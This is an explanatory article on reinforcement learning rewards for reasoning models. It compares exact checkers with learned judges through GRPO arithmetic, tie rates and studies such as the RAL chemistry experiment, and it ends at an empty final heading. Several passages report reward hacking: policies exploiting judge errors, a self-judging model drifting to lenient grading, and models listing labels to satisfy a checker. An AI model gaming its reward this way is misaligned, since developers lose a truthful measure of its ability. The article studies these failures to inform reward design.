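# Learned judges versus exact checkers as rewards for training reasoning models

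## How models are trained against checkers and judges

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers usually make one by applying reinforcement learning to a model that already produces fluent text. The model attempts a problem several times, something gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

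For mathematics and programming, the scorer is often an exact checker, a fixed program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the submitted code against a set of tests. The alternative is a learned judge, a language model or trained classifier whose verdict serves as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, repeats the usual advice to use an exact checker wherever the task allows one. An exact checker takes very little compute, scores the same answer the same way every time, and gives the model fewer flaws to exploit. Some experiments have nonetheless found that models learn faster or improve more with a graded score from a learned judge than with an exact check.

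### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. Many of the experiments train it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. The policy answers eight times. It draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to probabilities it has computed, so the eight outputs differ. Say that two of them end in 408 and the other six in 398, 418, 384 and so on. An exact checker with a binary reward gives the two correct outputs 1 and the rest 0. GRPO then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$, which measures how far that output lies above or below its own group:

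$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The mean here is 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct output gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they always do. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance will report +1.62 and −0.54.)

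Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the general formula for binary rewards. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, GRPO gives each correct output an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so outputs of the rarer kind get more weight. In a group of eight, a single success gets +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38, while a single failure among seven successes gets −2.65.

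Now comes the update. In the basic version every token of an output carries that output's advantage, so a correct line of working inside a failed attempt goes down together with the slip that spoiled it. For each output the procedure maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the output's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Raising $\rho_i$ pays when the advantage is positive and lowering it pays when the advantage is negative, but only up to a limit. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, there is nothing more to gain once a good output has become 1.2 times as likely as before. Most versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically an earlier copy of the policy. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which applies GRPO to questions about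 video, describes the limit as a guard against unstable updates and the penalty as a guard against drift.

The process then repeats with new prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made this style of training popular, sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions at every step and trained its first model for 10,400 steps.

Two properties of the formula matter once a judge replaces the checker. The first is that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by ten, doesn't change the advantages. The formula divides by the spread of rewards inside a group, so the size of the spread cancels out. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the update as driven by this spread, which is true only in that a group with no spread produces no update. If a judge scores two outputs 0.51 and the other six 0.50, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58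 (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator), as if two had been right and six wrong. A difference that may be only noise in the judge therefore affects the update as much as a difference between right and wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division. It would turn the same scores into +0.0075 and −0.0025.

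The second property appears with three or more distinct scores, when their relative spacing matters as well as their order. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) makes this point about its own judge. If two of the wrong answers above get half marks, perhaps because 398 and 418 are each only ten away from 408, the correct outputs now get +1.51, the near misses +0.30 and the remaining four −0.90. Two wrong answers are now above the group's mean, so the update makes them more likely.

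### Three choices behind one reward

Designing a reward involves three separate decisions: whether the score is graded or binary, whether a program or a learned model computes it, and whether it depends only on the answer or also on the reasoning that led there. People often combine all three when they contrast a "soft judge" with an "exact verifier".

The first two are easy to separate in code. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards that both come from running unit tests. The binary reward gives a program 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The other gives the share of tests passed, so a program that passes nine out of ten earns 0.9. This second reward is graded but has no learned component. A language model that receives an answer and must reply yes or no provides a reward that is learned but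 binary.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried all four combinations in one experiment in *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*. Their policy and judge each had 7 billion parameters, and they had trained the judge to reproduce the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter model. The questions came from Chinese school mathematics and from college examinations in dozens of subjects, each with a reference answer. The figures below are test accuracies after training with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each output with the average of the others in its group. Before training, the policy scored 43.4% on the mathematics questions and 15.0% on the college questions.

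| Scorer | Reward | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: does the output contain the reference answer? | binary | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| Program: word overlap with the reference answer | graded | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Judge: verdict | binary | 63.0% | 28.1% |
| Judge: probability behind the verdict | graded | 62.9% | 30.0% |

On mathematics, the gain over the binary program came entirely from using a learned judge, and replacing the judge's binary verdict with a graded one added nothing. Replacing the program's binary score with a graded one made results much worse, probably because word overlap marks down a correct answer that contains extra words. On the college questions, a graded verdict from the judge improved results by 1.9 points with this training algorithm and by 3.9 points with a second, but made no difference with a third. Someone who compared only the first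 and last rows of the table could have credited grading with all of the improvement.

The comparison somewhat favors the judge. The reference answers in the mathematics test set averaged between 34 and 54 words depending on school level, which makes them hard to grade by string matching. The 72-billion-parameter model used to train the judge also graded the final tests, although Su and colleagues found that it agreed closely with GPT-4o, a model from another company.

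The third choice is what the reward takes as input, and *DeepSeek-R1* uses several rewards that differ in this respect. On reasoning problems, a program checked the final answer and the output's format but left the course of the reasoning unconstrained. The model then began to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. A program computes this graded score without using the answer. For general requests, a learned model of helpfulness scored only the closing summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while a learned safety model scored both the reasoning and the summary. In one variant of the earlier *DeepSeekMath*, a learned model scored each step of the reasoning, and a token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores from that point to the end.

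### Where a judge's number comes from

A yes/no judge can supply a graded reward with no change to its prompt. Before a language model emits a token, it computes a probability for every candidate, so if the judge gives "yes" a probability of 85%, the reward is 0.85. Su and colleagues used this method in the last row of the table. The reward measures the judge's confidence, not how close the answer is to the truth, so a nearly correct answer gets almost no reward if the judge is certain it is wrong. Su and colleagues suggest that the two versions of their judge tied on mathematics because deciding whether two answers match is easy there, so the probabilities would be near 0 or 1.

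*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists to give partial credit. Before training starts, a language model breaks each prompt into separate requirements. A judge then decides whether the output meets each requirement, and the reward is the fraction met. In the paper's example, the response must have three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements gets a reward of 2/3.

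A scalar reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number instead of text. Developers typically train it on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model for R1 on 66,000 such pairs, using another of its models to choose the better response in each. The score's units have no meaning, but this doesn't matter in GRPO because normalization removes them. Other judges write a rationale before giving a verdict. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) points out that existing judges of this type still end with a coarse binary decision, so a long rationale doesn't necessarily produce a graded reward.

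Whether the judge sees the correct answer makes a large difference. In Su and colleagues' experiment, the judge received the question, the reference answer and only the last step of the policy's output, and had to say whether the two answers matched. A reference-free judge gets only the question and the output and must determine whether the output is correct, which Su and colleagues liken in difficulty to finding the first mistake in a solution. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, training the judge to tell reference answers from the policy's own answers without seeing the policy's reasoning. The judge scores each answer without a reference to compare it with, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the answer being a reference. This reward measures resemblance to the reference answers, which tracks correctness only to the extent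 that wrong answers can be distinguished from reference answers.

That judge also changes during training, whereas the one in *Beyond Majority Vote* stays frozen. A frozen judge is simpler to run, but the policy's outputs become less and less like those the judge was trained on. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) warns that a judge fitted only to the initial policy can go on rewarding cues that no longer separate good responses from the policy's current ones. One remedy, used in *DeepSeekMath*, is to keep retraining the reward model on fresh outputs mixed with 10% of older data. But a judge that improves too quickly can reject everything the policy produces. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) therefore updates its judge only while the judge's accuracy on the latest outputs is below a threshold. The judge's score counts only for outputs that have already passed a programmed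 check.

### Errors and reward hacking

Any scorer can be wrong in two directions. A false positive is a wrong output that it accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, gives arithmetical examples of both from exact checkers. One checker allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, which sounds strict, yet it accepted 10,001 where the answer was 10,000. In the other direction, a checker that expects 1/3 may reject 12/36. (How often real checkers do this is a matter for a later section.)

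In the group of eight from earlier, suppose the checker rejects one of the two correct answers. The accepted one now gets +2.65, and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as every wrong answer. If the checker instead accepts both correct answers and one of the six wrong ones, all three get +1.29, and the update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts.

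They also give the standard way to express how much of the signal survives. Write $\rho^+$ for the share of wrong outputs that a scorer accepts and $\rho^-$ for the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The average reward of a correct output then exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, correct outputs earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The difference, $J$, is 0.7, so learning should be slower but still move towards correct answers. If $J$ falls below zero, wrong answers earn more reward on average than correct ones.

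All of this depends on what "correct" means. If the aim is valid reasoning and not just a matching answer, a right answer reached by unsound reasoning is also a false positive, and an answer-only checker cannot catch it. For a judge that reads whole mathematical proofs, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) counts accepting a proof with even one expert-marked error as a false positive.

The calculation with $J$ also assumes that errors fall at random among the wrong outputs and among the correct ones, which is often not true. If a judge wrongly accepts outputs that share some feature, those outputs get positive advantages, the next update makes the feature more common, and the judge's error rate rises. The measured reward then increases while the policy gets no better at the task. DeepSeek gave this problem, known as reward hacking, as its reason for not using learned reward models on reasoning problems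 in R1. Even for general requests, it used rewards based on learned preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

Dash and colleagues used one model as both policy and judge. Such a model can raise its reward by writing better responses or by grading them more leniently. Without safeguards, its accuracy on an instruction-following test, scored independently by a program, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. They attribute the drop to the judge's drift towards answering "yes" to everything.

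Exact checkers are harder to exploit than learned judges, but they check only what their designers thought to check. Gupta and Joshi report a benchmark that asks models to infer a logical rule from examples, but its checker tests only whether the predicted labels are correct. Models trained on checkable rewards learned to list the labels one by one instead of giving the rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

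## Why graded scores can teach where pass/fail scores cannot

Under a pass/fail reward, a group of outputs that all pass or all fail produces no update, because their scores are identical. A graded score can still distinguish between those outputs. How much this helps depends first on how often such ties happen.

### Groups that carry no signal

Suppose the policy solves a particular prompt with probability $p$, and the $G$ outputs in the group are independent draws. All of them are correct with probability $p^G$, and all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of an uninformative group is therefore

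$$P(\text{uninformative}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model has a 2% success rate, the chance that eight outputs all fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, and the chance that all eight pass is negligible. At a 50% success rate, each chance is 1/256, so all eight outputs get the same pass/fail score only about 0.8% of the time.

| Success rate on the prompt | 8 outputs | 16 outputs | 64 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
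| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the policy solves 98% of the time produces as many ties as one it solves 2% of the time. Larger groups tie less often, but they take a lot of compute. At a 2% success rate, a group needs 35 outputs to bring the chance of a tie below one half.

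Here $p$ is the success rate on a single prompt. If the policy solves half the prompts in a training set 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, its average success rate is 50%. That rate would be ideal for a single prompt, but 85% of the groups of eight in this training set will be uninformative ties. The probability of a tie is convex in $p$, so any variation in difficulty between prompts raises the share of ties above what the average success rate suggests.

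Once a group contains at least one success and one failure, the exact mix matters much less. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that a GRPO update on binary rewards moves the policy towards the average correct output and away from the average wrong one. The size of the move is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for $k$ correct outputs in a group of $G$. In a group of eight, this is 0.50 for an even split and still 0.33 for a single success. Most of the learning signal lost on hard prompts therefore comes from groups with no successes.

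Ties can be common. The developers of one model for Indian languages lost 35–49% of their checker-scored groups to ties. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher rates when training models to recommend films, books and music in reply to requests on Reddit. The usual method picks one of the people who answered a request, then gives each recommended title a 1 if that person named it and a 0 otherwise. With a 2-billion-parameter policy writing eight lists per request, 55–80% of the comparisons between lists had no signal, depending on the dataset. Giving a title a 1 if anyone who replied had named it cut that share to 12–38%. Across ten settings, with models of 2 to 35 billion parameters, training with this change needed 25–53% as many steps to match the usual method's score at 2,000 steps.

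The reward in that experiment stayed binary throughout, so grading isn't the only cure for ties. A check that accepts more of the good answers can also work. (Part of the speedup probably came from removing the luck of which person's reply the method picked, which had accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages on the film data.)

### Ranking wrong answers

Suppose that all eight answers to 17 × 24 are wrong: two outputs end in 398, two in 418, two in 384, one in 308 and one in 4,080. A binary reward gives eight zeros. Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, a method for training a small model with the help of a larger one, give a wrong number $\hat a$ some credit for being close to the right number $a$:

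$$\frac{1}{1 + |\hat a - a| \,/\, \max(|a|, 1)}$$

This formula scores 398 and 418 at 0.976, 384 at 0.944, 308 at 0.803 and 4,080 at 0.100. If GRPO used these scores as rewards, the advantages would be +0.49 for 398 and 418, +0.38 for 384, −0.12 for 308 and −2.60 for 4,080.

The group now produces an update, but it may not be a good one. The answer 4,080 is correct except for an extra zero, and 308 results from adding 340 and 68 without carrying. Both could come from nearly perfect working, yet they are the only two answers the update discourages. A judge that reads the working might rank them above 398, but it might also rank the outputs by how confident they sound. A graded score breaks the tie in either case, but whether the policy improves depends on whether the higher-ranked failures really are closer to success.

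### Reward variance and the speed of learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general link between reward variance and the speed of learning. Reward variance is the variance of the reward over the outputs that the policy is likely to produce for a prompt. For a binary reward with success rate $p$, it equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and about 0.02 at 2%.

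Their first theorem puts a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The limit is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, so a thousandfold fall in variance raises the limit tenfold. The same limit applies to the true objective, whatever reward the training uses. It holds because low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly.

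A more accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks in the right order. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly may still give almost identical scores to all the outputs that the policy is likely to write, and training on it can then take arbitrarily long. Training can be fast even with a reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly, provided it gives a much higher score to one good output that the policy already produces reasonably often.

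The proofs assume exact gradients, computed over all possible outputs instead of a sample of eight, and an infinitely small learning rate. The lower limit holds for ordinary language models, but the accuracy result holds for a tabular policy, in which every possible output has its own adjustable parameter, so training on one output does not carry over to similar ones. The gradient in the proofs also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which matters when the standard deviation is small.

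Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on general instructions, with an existing reward model serving as the ground truth. One reward they used was a compressed copy of that model's scores, which kept every ranking but cut the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630.

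The compressed copy raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an ordinary reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, those gains leveled off sooner, and reward hacking could reverse them. In another test, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. High variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

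None of these tests involved reasoning problems or an exact checker, though Razin and colleagues note that the theory doesn't depend on where the rewards come from.

### Experiments with pass/fail and graded rewards

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example of tied scores. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about heart problems. Each question came with a checklist of at least four items, and a 120-billion-parameter judge decided separately whether an answer met each one. The researchers then applied eight reward formulas to the same judge verdicts on 6,000 training outputs, in 1,000 groups of six.

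Under a pass/fail formula that required a perfect checklist, 21 of the 6,000 outputs received a reward. At least 979 of the 1,000 groups would therefore have been uninformative, because every output in them scored zero. Some of the outputs that scored zero had earned about 90% of the available points. Under four of the graded formulas, including the two the researchers recommend, 62.2% of the outputs received some reward.

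These numbers measure how often a reward appears, not how well a policy learns from it, and the researchers didn't train a policy on the pass/fail formula. Training on the two recommended formulas raised accuracy on 500 held-out questions from 36.2% to about 50%. But a policy trained on another graded formula showed no significant improvement, even though that formula gave every output a score above zero.

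It's also unclear why the recommended formulas worked. Ahmadi and colleagues say one of them rewards success on long checklists more heavily, but its bonus for a long checklist multiplies all six rewards in a group by the same factor, which GRPO's normalization cancels. The other recommended formula has no such bonus and did equally well. The same judge graded answers in training and in the final test. The two successful policies also took nearly twice as long to respond as the starting model, so they may have gained partly by writing longer answers that covered more of the checklist.

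In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training a 14-billion-parameter policy to act as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The policy had to look up orders and products and then make the right changes to a database. A program compared the final database with the correct one. The binary reward required full success, while the graded one measured how many of the required changes were right. For each of five random seeds, the researchers collected one batch of 48 attempts and trained a separate copy of the policy on that batch with each reward, so the copies for each seed differed only in how the attempts were scored.

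| Reward | Share of required changes made correctly on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Binary | 0.484 |
| Three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) | 0.560 |
| Fully graded | 0.563 |

The fully graded reward beat the binary one by 0.079, and a three-level version kept 96% of that advantage. Scores differed within about 65% of groups under the binary reward, compared with 90% under the graded one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gain came from having any difference in scores to learn from when every attempt in a group failed. A judge that can reliably distinguish "hopeless" from "halfway there" might therefore be nearly as useful as one that gives precise scores.

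The comparison favors the graded reward because the test measure resembles it, although full task success was also 5.2 percentage points higher than with the binary reward. The 95% confidence interval for the main difference is wide, running from 0.009 to 0.149. Each policy received only one update, so the experiment can't show whether the binary reward would have caught up. Partial credit also can't help a policy that makes no partial progress. The two rewards did equally well with a 4-billion-parameter policy, which the researchers attribute to how rarely that policy completed the necessary steps.

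*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer training run. A 5-billion-parameter video generator was trained to solve puzzles by producing a video of the solution, using a version of GRPO with groups of 16. On mazes, the starting model succeeded 66.1% of the time, and 1,000 steps with a binary reward raised this to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle in which colored paths must join pairs of dots and fill a grid without crossing, a binary reward left the success rate where it began, at 2.4–2.5%. A graded reward brought the model to 72.2% on mazes and 7.9% on FlowFree. With 1,000 test puzzles, the difference between the two rewards is well within sampling error on mazes but not on FlowFree.

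The formula for ties predicts roughly this pattern, but the numbers don't quite fit. If every FlowFree puzzle had a 2.4% chance of success, about 68% of groups of 16 would be uninformative and the other 32% would still provide a learning signal. The complete lack of progress suggests that the successes were concentrated in a few easy puzzles and that the model had almost no chance on the rest. The graded reward could still give partial credit on those harder puzzles, with 35% of the reward for leaving the colored dots in place, 30% for connected regions of color, 20% for filling the grid and 15% for valid paths. A policy can earn some of this credit without getting near a solution, and in other tasks such credit has stalled learning.

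A program computed the graded reward in both the shop and the puzzle experiments, so they are evidence for grading rather than for learned judges in particular. Graded scores give a learned judge an advantage over a program only where nobody can write a program that measures partial progress.

### Rare success and late reward

A pass/fail check on the final answer provides limited information because few outputs earn the reward and the reward arrives only at the end. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) call the first problem spatial sparsity and the second temporal sparsity, and study them separately in a toy model that they can solve exactly. In this model, an agent chooses a sequence of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending close to a target.

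Making the target narrower slowed learning exponentially. According to the formula, an agent that starts four target-widths away takes more than ten times as long to learn as one that starts three widths away (the width here includes the agent's random exploration). Dividing the journey into more time steps did not change how long the agent took to learn to reach the target. The late reward only added a second phase, in which the agent learned to straighten its path.

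If reasoning models behave similarly, giving partial credit for the final result should matter more than scoring each step. One of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons is consistent with this. Performance fell from 0.563 to 0.510 when they concentrated the credit for the same graded result on the turns in which the database visibly improved, instead of spreading it over the whole attempt. The agent's earlier lookups received no credit because they didn't change the database, even though the final change was impossible without them.

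However, the toy model differs greatly from a language model. Its policy is linear and has separate parameters for each time step, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every token. Even in the toy model, when the situations varied enough between episodes, learning temporarily increased the agent's exploration, and the slowdown became polynomial instead of exponential.

### How normalization amplifies noise

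Graded scores have a drawback in GRPO, because normalization scales up even tiny differences. If eight wrong outputs were equally bad, a perfect judge would give them all the same score, say 0.11, and there would be no update. A real judge is slightly noisy and might give two of them 0.12, four 0.11 and two 0.10. The mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is about 0.0071, so the advantages are +1.41, 0 and −1.41.

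A group with two correct outputs scored 1, four half-finished ones scored 0.5 and two worthless ones scored 0 would get the same advantages.

On hard problems, groups with no correct answer can dominate training. At a 2% success rate, 85% of groups of eight answers are entirely wrong. A binary reward produces no update from these groups, while a graded reward produces a full-sized update from each, so the great majority of updates would come from the judge's ranking of wrong answers. If the errors in that ranking are random, these updates partly cancel over many groups and mainly waste computation. If the judge slightly prefers some irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, the updates all push the model toward it.

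*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the judge's score as the true reward plus independent random error, which makes it possible to estimate how often noise reverses the sign of an advantage. If the judge's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, subtracting the mean of a group of $G$ outputs leaves an error with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-1/G}$. Consider an output in a group of eight whose true reward is one standard deviation above the group's mean. Its advantage has the wrong sign about 14% of the time if the judge's error is as large as the true spread within the group, 30% if the error is twice the spread, and 46% if it is ten times the spread. Most outputs lie closer to the mean, so their advantages are reversed more often. A judge that works well on mixed groups can therefore be nearly useless on a group of similar failures, because the true spread shrinks while the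 judge's error stays the same.

Dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation can distort graded rewards far more than binary ones. In a group of eight binary rewards that aren't all the same, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Li, Jiang and colleagues prove this bound and contrast it with a graded reward equal to the share of people who named a title. If one person in 40 named it, the division can magnify that vote 40 times, giving it the same weight as a unanimous recommendation.

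They also saw a possible example of the damage when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on this graded reward. The run collapsed after about 850 steps, and its measured drift from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. But a 2-billion-parameter model trained stably on the same reward once they added controls on the length of its lists, and it did about as well as with the binary reward. The division improved results with both rewards at the 2-billion-parameter size, so it is not simply a mistake. They describe the bound as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

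Scaling up a judge's scores doesn't solve the problem of low variance. Razin and colleagues point out that when the true gradient is nearly zero, an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise, and scaling amplifies the noise along with the gradient. In their preliminary experiments, scaling didn't change the pattern of results.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) try to keep a reward model's ranking while limiting its influence. An exact checker first sorts outputs into correct and wrong, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model then ranks them only within each class. Wrong outputs receive rewards between $-\alpha$ and $+\alpha$, and correct ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. If $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1, every wrong output scores below every correct one.

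This arrangement protects groups that mix right and wrong answers, but not groups in which every answer is wrong. In those groups, the method stretches the scores so that the lowest becomes $-\alpha$ and the highest $+\alpha$, however close together they were. To compensate, Tao and colleagues multiply each prompt's rewards by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is smaller when the reward model's original scores were close together. This works only if the trainer does not then divide by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel the weight.

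A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the hybrid reward scored 66.3 on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, compared with 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. The reward model did worse than the checker here, but in a chemistry experiment, a judge that trained alongside its policy beat an exact checker. On mathematics problems like these, the checker rejects many correct answers, so some of the hybrid's gain may come from the reward model scoring those answers above the other rejected ones, rather than from ranking answers that are actually wrong.

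## An experiment in which a learned judge beat an exact checker

The chemistry result comes from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, a paper from the company Edison Scientific that introduces a method called Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). On three tasks, the researchers trained some policies with an exact checker and others with only a learned judge. The best judge-trained policies did about as well as the checker-trained ones on two tasks and much better on the third.

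### How the judge and the policy train together

RAL needs a set of questions with reference answers, but no worked solutions. On these three tasks, the policy attempts each question eight times, writing its reasoning and then a final answer. The judge is a separate language model that receives the question and one answer. Without writing any reasoning, it must reply with a single token, A if the answer came from the reference set or B if the policy wrote it. The probability the judge gives to A is the reward for that answer, and GRPO turns the eight rewards into advantages as usual. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of zero.

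The judge trains at the same time as the policy, on reference answers and the policy's latest answers with the correct labels. It never sees the policy's reasoning, so the policy learns to reason only from how its reasoning affects the final answer.

*Right in the Right Way* gives the standard formula for the score that an ideal judge of this kind would assign. If an answer $y$ has probability $\rho(y)$ among the references and $\pi(y)$ under the policy, the score is

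$$D^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y) + \pi(y)}$$

A multiplication problem has only one reference answer, so $\rho$ is 1 for the correct product and 0 for everything else. An ideal judge would therefore score every wrong answer at 0 and the correct one at $1/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on that problem. GRPO's normalization removes the difference between $1/(1+p)$ and 1, so the advantages would be the same as with a binary exact checker. So on a task with a single right answer, a judge trained this way can rank wrong answers only because it is not ideal.

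In practice, the judge falls well short of checking answers exactly. Few language models can multiply 4,217 by 3,586 in one token (the product is 15,122,162), but a judge can learn that the answer should have eight digits, begin with about 15 and end in 2. A wrong answer with these features looks more like a reference answer, so it gets a higher reward than a wrong answer without them. Once the policy's answers have these features too, the judge has to find other differences between them and the reference answers. The developers describe this as a curriculum that moves from superficial features to deeper ones.

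To stop the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy, RAL keeps a running average of the judge's accuracy and skips the judge's updates while that average is above a threshold. The threshold was 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other two tasks. After 20 or 50 skipped updates in a row, depending on the task, RAL updates the judge anyway.

This rule also keeps the judge from becoming an exact checker too early. On a task with one right answer, an ideal judge would misclassify only the policy's correct answers. With equal numbers of references and policy answers, its accuracy would be $1 - p/2$, where $p$ is the fraction of problems the policy solves. That is above 90% until the policy solves 20% of the problems, and above 75% until it solves half of them. While the policy is weak, the rule stops updates to any judge that accurate.

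On most tasks, the judge's prompt described a correct answer, so the judge did not have to infer the goal from examples alone. The multiplication prompt described the references as exact products, and the prompt for the second task listed the rules for a valid solution. Only the chemistry prompt gave no description beyond the question itself.

### Results on three tasks

In the multiplication task, a 0.6-billion-parameter policy had to multiply two four-digit numbers. In Countdown-Code, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy had to combine three or four given integers into an expression equal to a target number and write it to a short Python file. In the chemistry task, an 8-billion-parameter policy had to convert SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters, into a molecular formula. Ethanol, for example, is CCO in SMILES and C₂H₆O as a formula, so the policy had to supply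 the hydrogen atoms that the string leaves out.

| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 0.005 ± 0.008 | 0.449 ± 0.034 | 0.945 ± 0.016 |
| Exact checker | 0.938 ± 0.017 | 0.858 ± 0.024 | 0.679 ± 0.033 |
| Exact check × score of a judge the policy's size | 0.925 ± 0.018 | 0.854 ± 0.024 | 0.776 ± 0.029 |
| Judge the policy's size | 0.861 ± 0.024 | 0.718 ± 0.031 | 0.773 ± 0.029 |
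| Larger judge (4, 32 and 32 billion parameters) | 0.949 ± 0.016 | 0.878 ± 0.023 | 0.816 ± 0.027 |

The scores are from 800 held-out problems, with 95% confidence intervals. The Countdown-Code column shows average reward, not accuracy, because the program gives 0.2 to submissions that it can read but that fail the test. If every submission was readable, rewards of 0.878 and 0.858 mean that about 85% and 82% of problems were solved.

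Only the chemistry result is a clear win for the judge. The difference there is 0.137, far too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. On multiplication, the difference between the larger judge and the checker is 0.011, with an interval of roughly −0.012 to 0.034, and on Countdown-Code it is 0.020, with an interval of −0.013 to 0.053. Both are compatible with no difference, though matching an exact checker without access to its verdicts is still notable. The intervals are about as wide as one would expect from testing a single trained policy on 800 problems, so they leave out variation between training runs.

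The judge-trained policies also trained for longer. The developers' reason is that RAL has to learn its reward during training. The extra steps are fair in a test of whether the judge can catch up, but not in a test of which reward is better. On multiplication, the larger judges were still slightly behind the checker at 2,000 steps and had caught up by 3,000. On Countdown-Code, the 32-billion-parameter judge moved ahead by step 4,000. The reported score is each run's best result from any evaluation on the held-out problems, so a longer run also had more chances of a lucky high score.

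The successful judges were about seven times as large as their policies on multiplication, 19 times on Countdown-Code and four times on chemistry. On the first two tasks, policies trained with a judge of their own size did clearly worse than those trained with the checker. On Countdown-Code, performance plateaued or even declined with the smaller judges, while a 14-billion-parameter judge brought it close to the checker's result. A larger judge may detect subtler errors, but it may also pass on knowledge that the policy lacks, which an exact checker cannot do to the same extent. Size matters less for the chemistry result, since a judge of the policy's size produced 0.094 of the 0.137 gain.

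### Did ranking wrong answers produce the gain?

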